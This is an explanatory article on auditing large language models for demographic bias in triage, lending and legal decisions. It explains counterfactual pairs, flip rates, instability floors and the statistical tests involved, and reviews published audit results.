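# Bias audits of large language models in medical, lending and legal decisions: what has been tested and what has not

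## What is a bias audit of a language model?

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a large language model's outputs differ between groups of people in ways the task does not justify. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request (the prompt). Its outputs can affect how soon a patient sees a doctor, whether a bank lends, or what a court document says about a litigant. An auditor usually writes a case, makes a copy in which only one detail about the person changes, such as race or sex, gives both versions to the model and compares the answers.

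Models mostly supply decision support, which is output that a professional or organisation uses to make a decision about a person. How directly that output affects the decision varies a lot. In medicine, a model can be involved from a patient's first contact. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses (who sort patients by urgency) by nearly two-thirds. Laypeople also increasingly use language models for triage advice, according to *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026). Inside hospitals, the model's role is often less direct. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant with 1,028 users at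 a European university hospital, where staff mainly wanted summaries, look-ups and draft notes. A summary can still affect a decision, because a doctor who reads it instead of the record will act on what it includes.

Banks use AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). A model can also recommend a decision or write the reasons for a denial. In law, models mostly produce documents. A lawyer can ask for a letter, contract or brief, and a judge's staff can ask for a draft ruling.

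### From résumés to prompts

Auditors call two versions of a case a counterfactual pair if they differ only in a detail that signals group membership or circumstance. The case is usually a vignette, a short written description used in place of a full record.

The method comes from research on human employers. Its best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 paper, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which measured racial discrimination in hiring. Older audits had sent pairs of actors, one white and one from a minority, to job interviews, but the two actors still differed after coaching, and they knew what the study was about. To avoid these problems, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious written applications, a method British researchers had used since about 1970.

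Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, typically four to an employer. They randomly gave half the résumés a distinctively White name (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) and half a distinctively African-American one (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones). Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. A White name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of work experience. Because the names were assigned at random, only they could explain the gap.

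Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés, because an employer would notice the same résumé under two names, and relied on randomisation to even out the differences over thousands of résumés. A language model that starts every conversation afresh can be given the same text twice with only the name changed, which makes the comparison cleaner and much cheaper.

The versions differ in the cue, the detail that signals the group. Three kinds are common. An explicit label states the trait ("a 30-year-old Black woman"). A name suggests it. A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected trait, such as a neighbourhood. The US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can be proxies too, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

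A label states a person's group explicitly, but real files often omit it, and developers train models to be careful around it. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) used names in *What's in a Name?* partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when the prompt stated a person's race. Names are a less clear signal, because they may suggest social class as well as race, and a reader can miss the signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American by birth records but which many people do not perceive that way. An auditor can check directly whether a model picks up the signal. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked eight models to state the race and sex of invented job applicants, and in most cases the answer matched the intended one more than 90% of the time.

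The auditor then measures how differently the model treats the groups. The simplest measure is the gap in approval rates, which is the share of one group that the model approves minus the share of the other. For prices or ratings, the auditor can use the difference in averages. A gap in error rates compares how often the model is wrong about each group, for example how often it tells patients with a true emergency to wait. This measure requires a right answer for every case. Triage vignettes can come with one, and Bontrup used such answers to score the best models at 72.1% correct on 233 synthetic cases. Loan applications don't come with one because nobody knows at the time of the decision whether the borrower will repay. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the decision changes, in either direction. It can be high even when the gap in approval rates is zero. If a model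 denies ten applicants in a hundred only under a Black name and ten others only under a White name, the flip rate is 20% but the approval rates are equal.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 loan applications, each in a White-named and a Black-named version, and gets these results:

| | Model approves Black-named version | Model denies Black-named version |
|---|---|---|
| **Model approves White-named version** | 72 | 6 |
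| **Model denies White-named version** | 2 | 20 |

The model approves 78 White-named applications and 74 Black-named ones, a net gap of 4 points. The decision changes in 8 pairs, so the flip rate is 8%.

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, can help judge whether a 6-to-2 split is good evidence that the name matters. It uses only the eight pairs in which the two versions got different decisions, because the other 92 don't show which name does better. If neither name had an advantage, each of the eight would be as likely to go against the Black-named version as against the White-named one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that eight fair tosses come out at least as lopsided as 6 to 2, in either direction. Of the 256 equally likely sequences of eight tosses, 37 have six or more heads and 37 have six or more tails, so the p-value is 74/256,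 or about 0.29.

A fair coin tossed eight times would split 6 to 2 or more unevenly over a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of either bias or fairness. With eight changed decisions, only an 8 to 0 split would meet the conventional 5% threshold, since 7 to 1 gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the auditor had run 1,000 pairs and found the same proportions, 60 against 20, the p-value would have been below 0.0001. Some of the changed decisions may also be noise, since a model can change its answer when it gets the same prompt twice.

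The résumé experiment found a similar pattern in real data. Counting by advertisement, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that 8.4% of employers (111) favoured the White names and 3.5% (46) favoured the African-American names. The other 88% treated the two alike, mostly by calling nobody back. The difference of about 5 percentage points is hardly larger than in the invented loan data, but the counts are large enough that a test of whether equal numbers of employers favoured each group gave a p-value below 0.0001.

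### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. Salinas and colleagues illustrate disparate impact with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company failed to show that a diploma was relevant to the job.

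A counterfactual pair with an explicit label is close to a direct test of disparate treatment, because only the label differs and a systematic change in the answer therefore comes from the trait. A legal claim of disparate treatment still requires intent, and it is hard to say what intent would mean for a program. Salinas and colleagues argue that a name test measures the effect of names and not race, so its results can help show disparate impact but are not direct evidence of disparate treatment. They acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree.

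Paired tests miss much disparate impact. For example, a model might ignore names but mark down everyone with a short rental history. Both versions of each pair contain the same history, so the flip rate is zero, but the model may turn away far more applicants from one group. For similar reasons, Gaebler and colleagues call the paired test a conservative measure of disparate impact.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared the groups. The model gave a 5 more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones, but it gave a 4 or higher more often to White applicants. The groups received a 3 or higher at nearly the same rate. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have established bias, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications. When the researchers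 instead changed only names, pronouns and similar details within the same files, the eight models they tested generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. The racial differences were smaller in the models from the French company Mistral.

When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real files, the group differences hardly changed, but the models could still infer race and sex from what was left. Even with the names removed, then, a comparison of real pools measures the whole difference between groups without explaining it, while comparing a pair isolates one cause and misses the others.

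### When a different answer is right

Some differences in a model's answers are correct. Suppose a 25-year-old has sudden pain low in the abdomen. If the patient is a woman, a doctor has to consider an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding, and will want an early pregnancy test. For a man, the doctor can exclude that diagnosis and has more reason to suspect a twisted testicle, which can also cause abdominal pain. Identical advice would be wrong for at least one of them, so a flip rate of zero on this pair would be a defect. An auditor in medicine has to decide beforehand which differences a clinician would defend, and count only the rest as bias.

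Outside medicine, it is harder to decide which differences in a model's answers count as bias. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Julian Nyarko gave the example of a financial chatbot that offers more cautious investment advice to users with Black-sounding names. Those users have less money on average, and cautious advice suits people with less money, so they might end up more satisfied. But Salinas and colleagues list stigma and paternalism among the possible harms. Nyarko thinks any use of names as a stand-in for wealth should be a conscious choice, not an accident of training. Another objection is that the chatbot could just ask users how much money they have.

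### Two early audits

Two early studies audited many kinds of decision at once. Both are history now, since newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the company's model Claude 2.0. They used a language model to write yes-or-no questions about a person and kept 70 of them, ranging from approving a mortgage to ordering a medical test and granting parole. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They made 9,450 prompts by pairing each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, all stated explicitly. Another set of prompts used names to suggest race and gender.

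The researchers recorded the probability *p* that the model assigned to "yes", then converted it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a probability near 0 or 1 has little room left to move. Their discrimination score is the log odds for a given person minus the log odds for a 60-year-old white man. If the man had a 50% chance of a "yes", a person with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance.

Scores were positive for women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and negative for people over 60. The racial effects shrank when names replaced labels, and the effect for Black names was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers told the model that discrimination was illegal, or told it to ignore the demographic details, the average score fell to about 0.15, while the new decisions still correlated at about 92% with the old ones. But the questions had no correct answers,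 so Tamkin and colleagues could not tell whether any of the decisions were good. Each candidate was also described in a single paragraph, whereas a real loan or medical file may run to many pages.

Salinas and colleagues, whose study first circulated in 2024, found bias in the opposite direction. Their prompts asked for numbers, such as what to offer a named person for a used bicycle, car or house, what starting salary to propose, how likely the person was to win an election or a chess match, or how early a team would draft an athlete. They wrote 42 prompt templates, covering 14 tasks at three levels of detail, and ran each one 100 times with each of 40 names, which produced 168,000 responses from a version of GPT-4. Names common among white men generally got the most favourable numbers and names common among Black women the least favourable, and five other models produced similar results.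 For the bicycle, Nyarko told Stanford HAI, the suggested offer was $150 for white-sounding names and $75 for Black-sounding ones. The exceptions were basketball, where the results favoured Black athletes, and chess, where only the gender gap appeared.

Adding the make and year of a car to the prompt narrowed the gap, but adding a description of the house created a racial gap, and GPT-4's responses sometimes included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding an outside numerical estimate, such as a $15,000 valuation from the price guide Kelley Blue Book, worked far better and nearly eliminated the gaps in most scenarios.

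The difference in tasks may explain why the two studies' results pointed in opposite directions, though the models differed too. Claude had to judge whether a person should get something, while GPT-4 often had to estimate a market price. According to Nyarko, models learn real correlations between sellers' names and prices from their training data. Salinas and colleagues suspected that yes-or-no answers had been too coarse to reveal bias in some earlier work, but that cannot explain the difference here because Tamkin and colleagues measured probabilities.

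The result on anchors is encouraging for lending and medicine, where files contain many numbers, but it may not carry over. A Blue Book value is very nearly the answer to what to pay for a car, while a credit score or a blood pressure reading still leaves most of the judgment to be made. Also, none of the 42 templates concerned a loan or a patient.

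## How often would the model change its answer anyway?

In the invented loan audit, changing the applicant's name changed 8 decisions out of 100. To interpret that figure, the auditor needs to know how many decisions would have changed if the name had stayed the same. If that number is also about 8, the name may have had no effect. This baseline is the instability floor, the share of repeated runs of an unchanged prompt in which the decision changes. Published figures need it too, including the flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% that *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports for five models in emergency triage, and the differences between patient groups that Omar and colleagues found in 2025.

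### Why an unchanged prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

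In practice the answer can still change, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A graphics processor running a language model adds huge quantities of rounded numbers, in an order that depends partly on how many users' requests the provider is processing together. The reply to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the service is, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) points out. The company Thinking Machines Lab has written routines that avoid this problem, but they slow the main calculation by about 20%, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

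Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" and the answers diverged from there. The researchers also ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its scores on a mathematics competition test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which fell to zero with more precise arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern above temperature 0, with negligible numerical variation for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline cases are therefore the most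 likely to flip.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested three models from 2024, since superseded, on deliberately borderline questions. They took 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one and asked each model 20 times which party should win. Even at temperature 0, Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

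These percentages count every question on which even one of the 20 answers differed, so they are not instability floors. A question that splits 19 to 1 counts in full, though only 10% of the possible pairs of answers disagree. More runs would also push the percentages up. A flip rate compares one answer with one other answer, so its baseline has to be the share of pairs that disagree. The two measures can be far apart. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B carry out clinical tasks five times each at temperature 0.7. At least one run produced different orders in all 43 tasks where the model ordered anything, such as a test or a drug, while 78% of the pairs of runs differed.

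### Measuring the floor

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, provides the most direct measurement for fairness audits. A model acted as a clinical agent that triaged a patient, ordered tests, reassessed the patient after seeing the results, prescribed and wrote up the case. In August 2026, the researchers ran each of 16 invented vignettes ten times without changing anything and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Each vignette's ten runs form 45 pairs, so comparing the six decisions within each pair gave 4,320 comparisons.

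The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care, 14.2% for admission to hospital and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled substance. The last rate may be high partly because the prompt gave no criteria for caution. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, so all the differences came from the other 21.

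The software the researchers used to reach the model identified it as Claude Haiku 4.5, but they could not confirm this or see the model's settings. By late September they had tested five more models, and the floors ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, two models of nearly the same size. The order did not follow size, developer or hosting. The test used only sixteen vignettes, and the 95% confidence interval for the first model's floor runs from 5.6% to 11.7%. An earlier attempt with four vignettes gave 13.6%. Even so, the floors differ enough between models that an auditor can't use one model's floor for another.

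Setting the temperature to 0 removed most of the noise in the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. The floor fell to zero for three of them, and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. On a commercial service, the open model gpt-oss-20b still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature 0, down from about 10% at temperature 1. Majority voting, which means running a prompt several times and keeping the most common answer, helped less. With five votes, the first model's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting quickly settles a case that the model decides the same way nine times out of ten, but hardly helps when the model is split close to 50–50.

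The floor is therefore specific to a configuration, meaning the combination of model, prompt, settings, numeric precision and serving software. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring it separately for each decision, in both versions of the case, with the real system's settings.

### What a real effect adds

A flip rate below the floor does not show that a model is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues explain why in a short derivation.

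Let *p* be the probability that the model approves the first version of a case, and *q* the probability that it approves the second. Two runs of the first version disagree if one approves and the other denies. This can happen in two orders, so the first version's floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The second version's floor is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two is

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².

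Now run each version once. The decision flips if the model approves the first and denies the second, or the reverse, which has probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Subtracting the average floor from this leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*p* − *q*)². So

**expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (*p* − *q*)².**

Suppose the model approves the first version with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.8. The floors, meaning the rates at which two runs on the same version disagree, are 0.42 and 0.32, and their average is 0.37. Adding the squared difference in probability (0.1² = 0.01) gives an expected flip rate of 0.38. The model favours the second version by 10 percentage points, yet the flip rate is lower than the first version's floor. An auditor who measured only that floor would see fewer flips than noise alone should produce, and might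 call the model fair.

Counting the flips in each direction helps separate the effect from noise. In 100 such cases, the auditor can expect 24 flips in favour of the second version and 14 in favour of the first. The difference of 10 equals the size of the effect. McNemar's test, from the loan example, uses this split. It also works with a single run of each version and no measured floor, because noise alone is equally likely to flip an answer in either direction. However, 100 cases are too few here, since a 24 to 14 split has a p-value of about 0.14.

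Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of a model with the approval rates they had measured, and raised the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points in every case. The signed test detected the change in 94% of audits with 300 cases and 44% of audits with 100, but in fewer than 1% of audits with 16. But when half the cases moved up by 10 points and the other half down, the test detected something in only about 5% of audits with 300 cases. A model that favours women in some diagnoses and men in others could therefore pass. To find such effects, the auditor has to run both versions of each case many times.

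Auditors also have to account for the seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Giving both versions of a prompt the same seed removes some of the noise, so the result can't be compared with a floor measured across different seeds. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports results with the same seed and with different seeds. When the model Ministral 3 14B received an unchanged prompt with a new seed, its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid changed in 17.1% of pairs. Changing the patient's stated race or sex changed the decision in 7.6% of pairs with the same seed and 18.8% with different seeds. Only the 18.8% is comparable with the 17.1% floor, so the 7.6% doesn't show that the effect of race or sex is below it.

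Auditing at temperature 0 doesn't solve this problem if the real system runs at a higher temperature, because it can exaggerate a label's effect or miss it altogether. Suppose a label raises the probability of approval from 0.45 to 0.55. With ordinary sampling, this adds one percentage point to a flip rate that is already near 50%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the same label flips the decision every time, while the earlier shift from 0.7 to 0.8 would never flip it.

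### Noise from rewording

Repeating an unchanged prompt measures only part of the noise, because any edit can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence instead of changing the gender, it changed 14.1%. In a second test, two Llama models answered triage questions about 100 patients after edits to the text, including changes of gender and writing style. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, answers changed more than they did across repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 they changed no more than they did after rewording.

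The researchers also gave the two Llama models the questions from Anthropic's 2023 audit. The raw effects were again large, up to one unit of log odds for a Black label, but none of the 14 demographic differences could be clearly distinguished from the effect of rewording. This does not overturn the original result, which came from a different model.

The rewording baseline may be too strict, because a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning of a medical case, and the model should respond to that change. Comparing the total number of flips also ignores which way the answers moved. In their own test on biographies of professors and nurses, Yang and colleagues found that changing the gender caused only 0.7 points more flips than rewording did in the model Qwen3-32B. But making a biography female consistently lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Few answers flipped because the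 model usually favored one answer strongly. Where a model's probabilities are available, they are a much better guide than flips.

### What a null result can mean

When an audit finds no difference, it may have been too small to find one. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would find with a chosen probability, usually 80%. For paired results it is roughly 2.80 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and *n* is the number of pairs. In the loan example, *s* is about 0.28 and *n* is 100, so the minimum is about 8 percentage points. An audit with 100 pairs would therefore usually miss a true gap of 4 points, the size of the gap observed. With 1,000 pairs the minimum falls to about 2.5 points.

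The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. In the first part of their pain audit, Young and Matthews compared each group with White men on 30 or 60 pairs and calculated minimum detectable differences of 4 to 14 points for strong opioids. But all the pairs came from the same six cases, and rerunning a case gives very little information about other patients. When the researchers treated each case as a single observation, the confidence intervals extended as far as 25 points in one direction and 20 in the other.

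To show that a difference is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Usually, the model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Suppose the loan auditor had decided that gaps under 5 points were acceptable. The interval for the 4-point gap runs from about −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the audit failed to show equivalence, just as it failed to show bias. If 1,000 pairs had produced 40 flips each way, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 1.5 points and the model would pass. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of models that providers serve online, likewise treats an undetected difference as a lack of evidence unless there is an equivalence test.

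In the second part of the pain audit, from November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 50 cases written by clinicians to 17 configurations. On a pain scale of 0 to 10, 237 of 238 differences between groups were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, which is good evidence of equal ratings on this task. The evidence for equal opioid offers was weaker. Of the 238 differences in how often the model offered one, 229 were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5. Nine configurations also offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for any other group to be offered one more often.

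### Many comparisons

Audits often compare several groups, decisions and models, and some comparisons will look significant by chance. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests and none has a real effect to find, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be below 0.0025. Holm's method is less strict. The smallest p-value must still be below 0.0025, but the next only has to be below 0.05/19, then 0.05/18, and so on until one fails. If three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of patients with Hispanic women's names slightly higher than that of patients with White men's names, with a p-value of 0.015.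 This was the smallest of seven p-values, so it had to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and the difference was not significant under Holm.

For very large sets of tests, researchers often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results they accept. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the second part of their audit. Only 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after this correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after Holm's correction within their own groups of seven. Whether a result counts as significant therefore depends partly on which tests the researchers group together, so they should decide this before they see the results.

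Correcting for multiple tests also makes real effects harder, and in a small study sometimes impossible, to detect. With six cases, the strongest possible result is that all six differences point the same way. This happens by chance in 2 of 64 equally likely patterns, a p-value of 0.031. With seven tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.007 to count as significant, so no result on those six cases could have qualified, however biased the model was.

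## Does a patient's race or sex change the medical advice?

A patient's race or sex changes the advice in some audits but not in others. Most tests of emergency triage have found that altering the patient's race or sex changes some answers, though the average shift is often small and does not always disadvantage the groups that human doctors have treated worse. A large November 2026 audit of pain treatment found no reliable disadvantage for any group.

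Language models learn partly from text written by doctors, so researchers had reason to expect the models to repeat doctors' biases against women and Black patients. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 56% of the men but only 45% of the women received an opioid. In another study they cite, half of the White medical students and junior doctors believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did judged Black patients to be in less pain.

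### The first findings

In *Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four repeated discredited ideas about race, and their answers varied from run to run. In 2024, Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several medical tasks, including describing typical patients. When they asked for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, GPT-4 made the patient Black 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time, according to *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025). Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but many patients are White.

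These results show what the models learned from their training data. They don't show that a given patient would get different advice, because a model can invent stereotyped patients and still treat two described patients alike. Other early studies did compare patients, and most reported bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) reviewed 24 studies. Of the studies that looked for each kind of bias, 93.7% found gender bias and 90.9% found racial bias. Those percentages count studies and don't measure how large the differences were.

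### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a far larger audit in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The researchers compared the recommendations with a baseline from physicians and with each model's answers when the case stated no background.

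The audit covered four decisions. A smaller first version of the study, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) released as *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, offered the models these options:

- **Triage:** non-urgent or urgent.
- **Further testing:** none, basic tests such as blood work, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT or MRI scan.
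- **Treatment:** outpatient care, observation, a hospital ward or intensive care.
- **Mental health assessment:** indicated or not.

In the 2025 results, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The largest gap was in mental health assessments, which the models recommended for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The abstract of the *Nature Medicine* paper instead compares how often the models recommended an assessment with how often one was clinically indicated. The two comparisons aren't interchangeable, because a model that recommends too many assessments for everybody would exceed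 the clinical standard without treating any group differently.

The 2024 version gives more detail on race. In September 2024, it tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using 500 synthetic cases, 23 labels and an unlabelled control. All nine models' mental health recommendations differed significantly between some groups, but only two models' triage recommendations did. With the models combined, a Black label raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the models called fewer than two extra cases in a hundred urgent.

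The effects on mental health recommendations were much larger. GPT-4o's score for recommending an assessment rose by 40.6% when the patient was a transgender man, and Qwen2 72B's rose by 36.4% for bisexual patients. Some labels lowered the score, which fell by about 8% for Arab and Asian patients in the small model Phi-3.5 Mini.

Extra care is not always a benefit, since an unnecessary psychiatric assessment takes time and can carry stigma. But the small racial effect in triage is in the opposite direction from the one found in human staff. Young and Matthews note in *EQUITRIAGE* that, in earlier research, human triage staff gave African American patients lower urgency ratings than comparable White patients.

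Comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled one also mixes the effect of the patient's group with the effect of mentioning any background at all, which may itself lead a model to treat that background as relevant. Comparing two labelled versions, such as a Black patient and a White patient, avoids this.

### Many flips, but little direction

The EQUITRIAGE audit of May 2026 compared versions of the same patient labelled male and female. Young and Matthews took real visits to a Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019, gave each patient an invented first name, and made a copy with the opposite gender and a matching name. Five models, run at temperature 0, then assigned each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). There were 9,346 pairs.

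Besides the flip rates, the researchers reported how many flips made the female version less urgent for each one that made the male version less urgent. Together, the two figures give the net gap:

| Model | Pairs that flipped | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent | Net gap against women, in points | Flips with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 | 11.9% |
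| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 | 63.5% |

Nemotron 3 Super changed its answer nearly four times as often as DeepSeek V3.1, but its net gap was less than half as large and slightly favoured women. The gaps for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2 were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

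The last column gives a rough estimate of how often a model's answer flips by chance. With the name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a case are identical, so any flip is noise. The estimate is rough because removing the age also changes the prompt. By this measure, noise could account for all of the flips in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, but almost none in Gemini.

But DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male one (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44), which noise can't explain because it would favour neither sex. For chest pain, it rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in only 10. Chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack, so rating it less urgent could be dangerous.

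A further test suggests that gender, and not just the change in wording, caused the difference. When the researchers replaced a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its answers, but they became more urgent as often as less urgent. When they kept the name and changed only the gender, DeepSeek changed 11.0% of its answers, and the female version received the less urgent advice 1.57 times as often as the male version.

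The age pattern also differed from the one in human medicine. Among human heart attack patients, the gap in death rates between women and men is widest at younger ages. Gemini 3 Flash showed no disadvantage for women under 45, but among patients aged 65 and over it rated the female version less urgent 2.13 times as often as the male version. An auditor who looked only for the known human bias could have missed this.

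A check against outcomes would also have missed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients it gave the same level, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Young and Matthews conclude that auditors have to test both properties.

The net gaps in Young and Matthews's audit, from −1.8 to 4.4 points, are similar in size to an estimate from a 2025 study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux. In that study, Guerra-Adames and colleagues used a language model to estimate that the same patient received a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often as a woman than as a man. Young and Matthews call the bias in their own audit substantially larger, but they compare a ratio of flips with a difference in rates.

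The audit's vignettes omitted much that a triage nurse would see, such as whether the patient could walk, and even the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the nurse's triage level only 44.3% of the time. Telling the models to ignore demographics didn't reliably help. DeepSeek's ratio stayed at 2.12, and GPT-4.1 Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

### Race and sex together

Testing race and sex separately can miss a bias that affects only one combination, such as Black women. Lee and colleagues therefore took records from a public sample of the same Boston hospital's data and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of six racial groups and two sexes. They asked seven models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, to assign triage levels.

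GPT-4o mini showed the largest gap, with an average level of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men (lower is more urgent). No model gave White men the most urgent average rating. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet) showed a significant difference between the sexes, and all three rated women as more urgent. In EQUITRIAGE, which used patients from the same hospital, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rated men as more urgent, so the difference between the studies is more likely to come from the models or the prompts than from the patients.

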